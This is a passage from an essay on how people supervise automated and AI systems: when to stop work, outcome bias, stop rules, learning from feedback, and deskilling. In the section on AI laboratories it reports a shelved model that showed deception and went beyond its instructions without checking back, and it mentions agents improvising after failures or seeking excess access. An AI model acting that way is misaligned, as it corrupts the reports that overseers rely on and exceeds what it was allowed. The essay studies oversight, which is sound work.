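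With these figures, releasing at once is the best choice only if the risk is below about 0.01%. Writing the test is best from there up to about 1.9%, and holding for a day is best above that. Supervisors who consider only releasing or holding will overlook the test, which is worth writing at risks far below the 0.2% threshold for holding and still beats holding at risks up to about nine times that threshold.

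People often make two mistakes with the formula. One is to leave the harm that stopping does out of the cost of stopping. Switching off a benefits system mid-month, for example, may leave everybody unpaid. The other is to rely on expected loss when one bad outcome could end the organisation. Expected loss understates that danger, because a bankrupt firm doesn't get another 499 chances to recover the loss.

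### Why good stops look like mistakes

If a supervisor makes 500 stops at exactly the threshold, on average one of them prevents a loss. The stops cost £1,000,000 in total and save £1,000,000, so they break even, but the other 499 will look unnecessary afterwards. Even at a 5% risk, 25 times the threshold, 19 in 20 stops will look unnecessary. A supervisor who makes one threshold stop a month has a 79% chance of going ten years without preventing a loss.

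Managers who judge each stop by its result will therefore conclude that the supervisor is too nervous. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means rating a decision by how it turned out when the outcome gives the judge no new information about how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988).

In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the odds in both versions. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, although all seven had shown this bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues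 repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the effect again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

In another of the experiments, closer to the supervisor's situation, a man takes a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, then learns what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. A supervisor who halts a release that turns out to be sound is like the man who missed the $300.

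The students gave the man a slightly lower rating when he gambled and won (7.5) than when he played safe and missed the prize, so this experiment doesn't show that people prefer a lucky gambler to a careful one. But playing safe earned him $200, whereas a stop costs the trading team £2,000 and may get the developer an angry phone call. Managers probably judge unnecessary stops more harshly than the students judged the man for playing safe, but Baron and Hershey did not study managers or punishment.

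Their last experiment looked at whom people trust to make decisions. Students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary half-red deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck is a poor one. So the classmate who lost both times had decided better than the one who won both times. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Managers who promote people for their results in this way will give authority to people who were lucky.

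Supervisors can learn the wrong lesson from a clean record. Someone who accepts a one-in-500 risk every month has a 79% chance of going ten years without a failure, and would then probably have a reputation for good judgement. Lewis and Simmons (2019) found that people work harder to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, and suggested that this is because people expect to be judged by results. Their research was not about stopping work, but if that explanation is right, people will put very little effort into a check that has one chance in 500 of finding anything.

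Telling managers about outcome bias won't remove it, as the seven students show. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision from the point of view of the person who made it, using only what that person knew at the time. That requires a record, so before anyone knows the result, the supervisor should write down the suspected danger, a rough estimate of its probability and what would be lost by stopping. Managers should review some decisions to carry on in the same way, or only the people who stopped will have to explain themselves. Even a good record won't help a supervisor much if their employer doesn't protect people who stop work.

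### When the gains and losses fall on different people

The threshold treats a loss as a single sum, no matter who bears it. That is reasonable when a firm risks its own money, but it often isn't when the work affects the public.

Suppose that each month a program that handles benefit claims saves 10,000 claimants half an hour each and wrongly cuts off 50 others, who lose £800 each. At £12 an hour, the time saved is worth £60,000, while the lost payments total £40,000. On these figures, the office should keep the program running.

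The reason for adding up gains and losses in this way is that everyone counts. Half an hour is a small benefit, but 10,000 people receive it, and an office that refuses to add treats most of them as if they didn't matter. Stopping can also harm people. If caseworkers used to cut off 80 people a month by mistake, going back to the old system would harm 30 more people a month. But the £40,000 may be too low, since someone without savings who loses £800 may miss the rent. If each lost pound counts for more than one and a half pounds' worth of saved time, the losses outweigh the gains, and even someone who believes in adding them up can want to stop the program.

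But enough small gains can always outweigh the losses again. If the program served 100,000 people and still cut off 50, each lost pound would have to count fifteen times as much for the losses to outweigh the gains. Adding up gains and losses sets no limit on what the 50 can lose. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this way of reasoning treats separate people as if they were one person, who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. Here, the people who lose their rent money get nothing back from the half-hours other people save. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a technician suffering painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast, and Scanlon thinks one should do it however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. On this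 view, there is a limit to what an office may make any one person bear for small benefits to others.

Defenders of adding have a good answer from Alastair Norcross, who points out in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept the higher one for convenience. A strict limit on what anyone may suffer seems to rule out ordinary roads, and any benefits office that makes serious mistakes. The best reply is that drivers mostly share both the risk and the convenience, so each can expect to gain from the arrangement. But the program's errors may fall repeatedly on the same kind of claimant, such as people with irregular earnings, who can't expect to gain from the program.

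That reply seems right for the benefits office, though it supports a limit on concentrated harm that nobody repairs more than a ban on all serious harm. The office may not have to choose between the two views, because it could let the program approve claims while a caseworker checks every proposed suspension before a payment stops. If the program proposes 400 suspensions a month and each check takes half an hour at £25 an hour, the checks cost £5,000. Someone who adds up gains and losses should accept this if the checks prevent more than £5,000 of the £40,000 loss, and someone who wants a limit should prefer it to leaving the program alone. The arrangement only works if caseworkers check each case properly, and people who approve a long series of prompts often don't. Where no such arrangement is possible, the two views conflict, and senior managers should decide in advance how much one person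 may lose, so that a supervisor doesn't have to decide in a hurry.

### Stop rules fixed in advance

People can set a stop rule while they are calm and nobody is waiting for the result. A well-known example is the go-around in aviation, in which pilots break off a landing, climb away and try again. Airlines set conditions for a stable approach, including speed, rate of descent and the position of the wheels and flaps. If the aircraft doesn't meet them by a set height, the crew must go around.

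Most flight crews continue an unstable approach even though the rule requires them to abandon the landing and go around. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, found in its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that only about 3% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around. Most of the others ended in an uneventful landing, which is probably part of the reason crews break the rule, since each safe landing gives them more evidence that it is too strict. Some of the criteria may really be too strict, and a go-around carries its own risks, but a rule that crews ignore about 97% of the time rarely settles in advance whether they will abandon a landing.

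Stop-work authority, common in the oil industry and in construction, by contrast gives any worker the right to halt a job that looks unsafe but leaves the worker to judge when to do so. In the trade magazine *Drilling Contractor* (2011), Ragain and colleagues reported a survey in which employees said they stepped in for about two of every five unsafe acts they saw. People tend to describe their own conduct favourably, so the true share may be lower.

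An organisation that supervises software has an advantage over an airline because it can build the stop into the process. If the program pauses automatically when it meets the stopping condition, nobody needs the courage to stop it, and it continues only if a named person decides that it should.

Suppose the benefits program normally gets 1% of its suspensions wrong, and a caseworker checks 100 of them at random every week. Under the office's rule, the program stops issuing suspensions if four or more are wrong. At the normal error rate, chance alone will trigger this about once a year. If the error rate rises to 5%, the rule has a 74% chance of stopping the program in the first week and a 93% chance of doing so within two. Managers can decide in advance whether to accept one false alarm a year, and if everyone agrees to it then, nobody needs to defend the stop when it happens.

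Such a rule covers only the danger that somebody thought to measure. It would miss a program that wrongly suspends very few people if those people are the most vulnerable. Supervisors therefore need the authority to stop the work for reasons the rule doesn't cover. Waiving the rule should be harder than stopping, because the pressure at the time nearly always favours carrying on.

### Two laboratories that gave up time

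AI companies face the same decision about their own models. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this led the company to expand its safety tests and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted because it could not show that the danger was absent, much as the developer should hold a release that he or she cannot call 99.8% safe.

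Stopping put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that its rival Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were sound enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). These faults are serious in a product that people will supervise, because a deceptive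 agent corrupts the logs and summaries that supervisors rely on.

Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests that OpenAI had a standard before it saw the results, but doesn't show how exact that standard was. The delay was short, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The public will probably never learn what GPT-6.1 would have done, so it can judge the decision only by what the tests had shown.

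In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, and smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Woods would recognise the timing as unusual, since organisations mostly give up output for safety just after something has gone wrong.

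The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. If the purpose was to give the world more time, the delay added very little. But the estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks. If they fix a security flaw that could have let someone steal the model, the delay may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as before. To judge that, outsiders would need to know which security and alignment work Anthropic meant to finish by January, and whether it would wait longer if the work was not done.

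## How experience turns into judgement

The threshold for stopping depends on the probability of harm, which a supervisor usually has to judge quickly and without figures. Experienced people in some other occupations do this well. Psychologists have studied how they learn to do it, and why people in some jobs learn very little from years of practice.

The best-known account comes from Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders choose what to do when lives depend on it and they have only seconds. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first chief he interviewed told him "I don't make decisions" and said he just followed protocol.

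Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described one difficult and unusual fire from start to finish. The interviewers then went through each account again along a timeline and found 156 points in total where the commander could have acted differently. Commanders showed signs of comparing two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew the usual response to it.

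Klein's team called this recognition-primed decision making. The commander recognises a pattern, which brings one plausible action to mind. He imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work at this fire. If it would, he acts. If he sees a flaw, he adjusts the plan, and he turns to another option only if he can't fix the first.

This evidence comes from the commanders' memories, and the researchers had to infer many of the decision points because the commanders rarely felt they were choosing. But the interviewers pressed first for signs that the commanders had deliberately compared options, and accepted another account only when they found none, so their questions probably didn't produce the result. A bigger limitation is that the study doesn't measure how often the commanders are right.

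A supervisor can work in the same way. When an agent fails to upload a file and starts looking for somewhere else to put it, a developer who has seen agents improvise after a failure recognises what is happening, imagines where the file could end up and stops the run. Someone who hasn't may only notice that the agent is still busy.

### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, so he and Klein expected to disagree. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that they mostly agreed, and concluded that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions.

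One condition for turning experience into good judgement is that the environment contains reliable cues, meaning stable connections between what a person can observe and what happens next. A burning building usually shows some sign before it collapses, whereas public information is almost no help in predicting a share price. The cues don't have to be certain. Poker players can become skilled at spotting good bets even though they lose many of them.

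The other condition is enough opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". People who lack this opportunity still have hunches, and may feel just as sure of them. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging a hunch by the setting and the person's chance to learn its cues, and giving little weight to the person's confidence.

People also have trouble applying what they learn on one task to another. Auditors who are expert at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and a developer who is good at finding faults in code may have no particular skill at spotting false claims in an agent's report about its own work. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who had seen an AI system do one task often could not predict from that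 how well it would do another.

Plentiful feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings with accurate feedback "kind" and those with missing or biased feedback "wicked". His example of a kind setting, given in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), is weather forecasting, where the forecaster soon finds out whether it rained. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of a wicked one, in which an early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself, and each prediction that came true gave him more reason to trust his judgement.

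Hogarth et al. (2015), in *Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, explain the problem as a mismatch between the setting where someone learns and the setting where they apply that learning. A supervisor who gets to know one model and then supervises its replacement may face this mismatch.

### What supervisors of AI can learn from

AI systems do give some reliable cues, such as a request for more access than the job needs, which is worth noticing whichever agent makes it. But the quality of an explanation, which people use to judge colleagues' work, is a much less useful cue with AI. A junior colleague who is out of his depth often hesitates or writes something muddled. Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that language models produce fluent explanations with caveats and self-doubt, which makes them look as though they are checking their own work. This tempts the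 supervisor to relax.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. On the last question, students adopted its answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the conversation itself gave students no useful warning of a false answer. The researchers had also told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so an agent that makes an honest mistake may be easier to catch.

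Feedback is a bigger problem than cues, partly because overriding a decision hides what would have happened. Suppose a caseworker refuses a suspension that the benefits program proposed. The claimant keeps getting paid, and usually nobody finds out whether the program was right. If the caseworker approves a wrong suspension, the claimant may appeal. So she can learn that she trusted the program too much, but rarely that she trusted it too little. When the program proposes paying someone too much, she rarely learns of either mistake, because few people appeal against an overpayment.

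Supervisors may take the silence as a sign that all is well. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which people learn the truth about an AI system only when they verify its output. When they use it without verifying, they come to view it too favourably. This is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding, but it is a fair description of the benefits office.

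Supervisors can also pick up an AI system's mistakes from working with it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes an earlier study in which trainees took advice from an AI system with a systematic bias and later reproduced the bias when they made decisions without it. Someone who learns what a normal case looks like from the system's output will probably think its usual errors are normal too.

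### One lesson every hundred days

Suppose a supervisor handles 50 cases a day and the system gets one in 1,000 wrong. That makes one error every 20 working days on average. If somebody later traces a fifth of the errors and tells the supervisor, that gives the supervisor one lesson every 100 working days.

If the employer replaces the model every three months (about 62 working days), the supervisor gets an average of 0.6 lessons from each version. The chance of getting none is about 54%, and the chance of getting at least two, the minimum needed to see any pattern, is about 13%. If errors take four months to come to light, every lesson is about a version that the employer has already replaced.

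These rates are invented, but they show that supervisors learn about bad systems much faster than about good ones. If the system got one case in 50 wrong, the same supervisor would see a failure to learn from every five days. As the system improves, each failure is more surprising and the supervisor has had less practice at spotting it.

### Whether people learn where a system fails

People can learn an AI system's error patterns quickly when feedback is immediate. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out at once. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

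Over 50 rounds, people's accuracy rose from 62% to 86% when high confidence meant the AI was probably right. People did about as well when the AI was systematically overconfident or underconfident, because they learned to adjust for it. People had much more trouble when high confidence meant the AI was probably *wrong*. Average accuracy in that group reached only 69%, and 44% of the group had not learned the pattern by the end.

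Few settings would be easier to learn in, because the AI was wrong half the time and participants saw about 25 failures in roughly nine minutes. The supervisor in the example above would need ten years to hear about that many.

Jones and colleagues compared how often people followed advisers with and without feedback. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without the answers, they followed the accurate adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. The researchers had predicted that participants would pick up indirect signs of unreliability, such as contradictions, but found no evidence that they did.

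Even prompt feedback often has no visible effect on how reliable people think an AI is. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI for 30 rounds each. After every round, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of rounds, the estimate didn't change.

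Keeping the same estimate of an AI's reliability after seeing a new result may sometimes be sensible. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 90% of the time, with as much confidence as ten past cases would justify. By the standard formula for updating such a belief, one more success should raise the estimate to 90.9%, which many people would report as 90% again. A failure should lower it to 81.8%. Biswas and colleagues also found that people were more likely to change their estimate when the result was far from what they expected. A rare failure by a trusted system is therefore likely to change a supervisor's estimate, as long as the supervisor hears about it.

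It is less clear that one obvious mistake puts people off. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who had probably just seen the AI make an obvious mistake adjusted their view after its next recommendation 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But these cases were concentrated among people who rarely adjusted their view anyway, and accounting for that removed most of the difference.

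### What an update does to this knowledge

A supervisor who learns where a system fails can suddenly lose the benefit of that knowledge. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept its verdict or give up some earnings for a guaranteed correct answer. To do well, they had to learn which objects Marvin misjudged, such as blue squares.

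After 75 rounds, an update raised the accuracy of the AI, Marvin, from 80% to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If the errors moved to other objects, players did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. The penalty for wrongly accepting a verdict was four times the reward for rightly accepting one, so the result applies best to work where misplaced trust does serious harm.

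After an update, a language model can fail at tasks that the previous version handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 121 and 296, and the newer ones failed 17 to 40 of those. These were not simply the problems that were hardest for the older version, and no single warning sign predicted the failures across tasks and models.

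Larger models may lose fewer correct judgements when they are upgraded. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models as judges of search results and found that these losses gradually shrank as one model matured. Even so, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements wrong that Llama 3, an earlier open model from Meta, had got right.

Experienced supervisors may be especially vulnerable to model updates, because they rely on things the system has always done without being asked. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that performance got worse after a model update in 22.9% of the cases it examined. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements missing from the instructions. One minor update made OpenAI's GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim.

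An update can also prompt people to start learning again. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that users settled on a way of phrasing their requests within a few sessions, then mostly kept to it. Those who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to experiment again. The study measured how people word requests, not how carefully they check answers, and these users had chosen the new model. Supervisors have no reason to reassess a model if their employer changes it without telling them.

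### Restoring the missing feedback

One remedy is to record a prediction before seeing the AI's output. A caseworker can write down what she would decide and how sure she is. A developer can note which files a change should touch and how likely it is to cause trouble within a month. Having a written prediction makes it harder for them to believe later that they suspected the problem all along, and a mismatch between the prediction and the output suggests where to look more closely.

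Making a prediction probably isn't enough unless people can also compare it with the outcome. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, everyone gave an answer and a confidence rating before hearing any advice, but those who never saw the correct answers failed to tell good advisers from bad ones.

Somebody therefore has to trace a sample of cases to their outcomes. The same experiments are the best evidence for this, although their participants got feedback within minutes and on every question. In the example above, following up a random tenth of all cases would raise the share of errors that come to light from 20% to 28%, but the supervisor would still learn of an error only once every 71 days. If the supervisor could pick a tenth of cases that contained half the errors, they would learn of one every 33 days. Any sample needs some unfamiliar cases and some random ones, and it makes sense to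 add cases that contradict the supervisor's prediction.

The sample should include decisions that the supervisor overrode. A second caseworker can investigate a few of the suspensions that the supervisor refused, and a developer can run a rejected change on a test copy of the system. Otherwise, no one will find out which overrides were needless.

Supervisors can also record the failures they find in a shared log for each version of the model. Twenty people who each get an average of 0.6 lessons from a version have about 12 between them, which may be enough to show a pattern. The closest evidence comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), in which some participants received descriptions of how an AI behaved and where it failed. In one task, the descriptions made them more accurate, but they would have done better by accepting everything the AI said.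 In another, they outperformed both the AI and people working alone. The descriptions helped people catch errors, but part of the benefit came from relying more on a system that was better than they were.

A log can also show how much the supervisor contributes. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who introduced and who caught each error when a person worked with a lead AI agent and the agents it led. The person caught 12% of the led agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Three experiments are too few to tell whether the person was learning, and such a log leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

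When a new version arrives, the team can run the logged failures through it on the first day to see which ones remain. This won't reveal the errors that Sheng and Lu counted, which occur in cases the old version got right, so the team should also log a sample of successes. Until the new version has a record, the team can also try what Klein calls a premortem, in which everyone imagines that a plan has ended in disaster and takes two minutes to write down why. This brings out doubts people might otherwise keep to themselves, but it doesn't show which doubts are justified.

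Supervisors have more to learn from if they also review near misses, which are errors that a test, a colleague or an automated reviewer stopped in time. If there are nine near misses for every error that somebody traces, the supervisor in the example gets a lesson every ten days instead of every hundred.

The closest evidence that such reviews would work comes from nursing. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. This is an example of tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person cannot fully put into words. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, including some that had not appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection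 in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which researchers then used to create a training programme.

Those nurses had seen many sick babies and had found out from blood tests whether they were right. Supervisors who have never had such feedback may offer only untested hunches, so reviewers should check their explanations against the records.

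## Keeping the skill that checking depends on

The neonatal nurses recognised infections in babies they were looking after, but someone who supervises an AI system may not have done the work for years, or may never have done it. This may not be a problem, since an editor can spot a bad novel without being able to write a good one. Bainbridge's warning that skill fades without use matters only if checking depends on that skill.

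A supervisor may lack a skill for three reasons. The skill may have faded since a machine took over the work, which is called deskilling. It may never have formed, because the machine was there from the start. Or the supervisor may have learned wrong habits from the machine. The distinction matters to an employer because practice can restore a faded skill but strengthens a wrong habit.

### Skill that never forms

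The clearest evidence on learning comes from a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The 52 participants were developers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that runs alongside other functions and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half could use a chatbot that saw their code and could write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

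The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. A gap that large would arise about once in a hundred such experiments if AI made no difference. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores appeared at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

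The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. This gap is a problem for supervision because diagnosing errors is a large part of checking an agent's code.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

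| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
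| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for code or fixes without much explanation averaged 33% on the quiz, while the other 12 averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI. Asking for explanations may well protect learning, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who were more curious or more able probably asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows how much of the difference would remain after a month.

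Coding agents leave people with even less to do than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users met more of the game's requirements but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups had to add features without the agent, the agent users lost most of their lead, although they started from better code.

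Students who reviewed the agent's changes still understood their code less well than the average chatbot user. The seven who accepted edits one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically, but those seven had also known more at the start.

The result is weaker evidence about supervision than it looks, though. Half of the questions tested whether students remembered what their code contained, which a supervisor can look up. The agent users also did worse when asked what a snippet was for, but there was no reliable gap on questions about how changing a snippet would affect the game, the kind of question code reviewers regularly have to answer.

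Managers can easily miss this kind of loss if they judge people by the work they do with AI. Novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles, which people solved better while using AI than they did alone afterwards. In a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school students, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on the later unaided exam by 17%.

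### Skill that fades

Aviation has the longest record of people supervising machines that do their old job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and steer by hand was mostly intact, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the aids off.

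The pilots' thinking skills were worse. Without the navigation computer, seven pilots misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong. Five never checked the other altimeters, which were working, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Someone supervising a software agent can make the same mistake by noticing that its report is odd but not checking it against another source.

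Nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the evidence that their skills had faded is indirect. They reported that they had trained thoroughly early on to navigate without the computer but had not practiced recently. The inference is reasonable, because a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite found the same split in pilots who had stopped flying for four months. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that closely following what the automation does may keep these skills alive, but the pilots who daydreamed may always have been weaker navigators.

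Later work is less reassuring about manual skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies may not conflict, because they measured accuracy differently. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as being more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude, while the later study compared average deviations, so a pilot could have become noticeably less precise and still have done well in the 747 simulator.

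Newer evidence from medicine is disputed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

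*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. It also points out that the doctors were not randomised, so seasonal variation, a longer trend or a change in the patients could explain the fall. The last of these is hard to dismiss because, once a centre has the system, somebody decides which patients get it. If those at higher risk do, unaided detection will fall even if the doctors are as skilled as before. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but researchers can adjust only for recorded differences.

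A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better at the end than at the start, so the AI helped them while they used it but did not measurably improve their own skill.

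Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, who found no decline in doctors' unaided performance after AI arrived. That finding fits poorly with Pedersen and colleagues' explanation, unless the doctors' improvement over the three years hid a decline.

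The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI. It didn't improve their detection, and if they ignored it, they had no reason to lose skill. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Hospitals that use AI have good reason to keep measuring how well their doctors do without it, but the evidence doesn't yet establish that AI makes doctors worse.

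Developers who use AI may be getting less practice at working out what causes bugs, even if they fix bugs as often as before. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they spent less time reading documentation and less time stepping through code with a debugger, a tool that runs a program one line at a time. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before.

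### Habits learned from the machine

Pedersen and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less while they used AI for colonoscopy. Doctors who get used to waiting for the system to mark a growth may search less of the screen, even when the system is off. They would still be able to recognise an adenoma if they looked at it. This habit would explain why detection might fall within three months and recover once the AI had gone, although nobody has shown that doctors in Poland developed it.

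Some trainees who took advice from a biased AI system later repeated its bias when working without it. Working unaided wouldn't have corrected them, because they would have practised the same mistake. They needed to compare their decisions with a correct answer from another source, such as a laboratory result or a second expert. Time away from AI, which people often recommend to keep skills from fading, is at best part of the remedy for a wrong habit.

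### Whether a supervisor must be able to do the work

Some people who supervise AI every day think the worry about losing skills is misplaced. In Anthropic's interviews with its own engineers and researchers, published in December 2025, one admitted to losing skills as a software engineer but said the skills could come back if needed. Another objected that people who worry about getting rusty are assuming coding will one day return to how it was. Several compared the change to earlier ones, such as when new programming languages began managing a computer's memory automatically and most programmers stopped learning to do it themselves.

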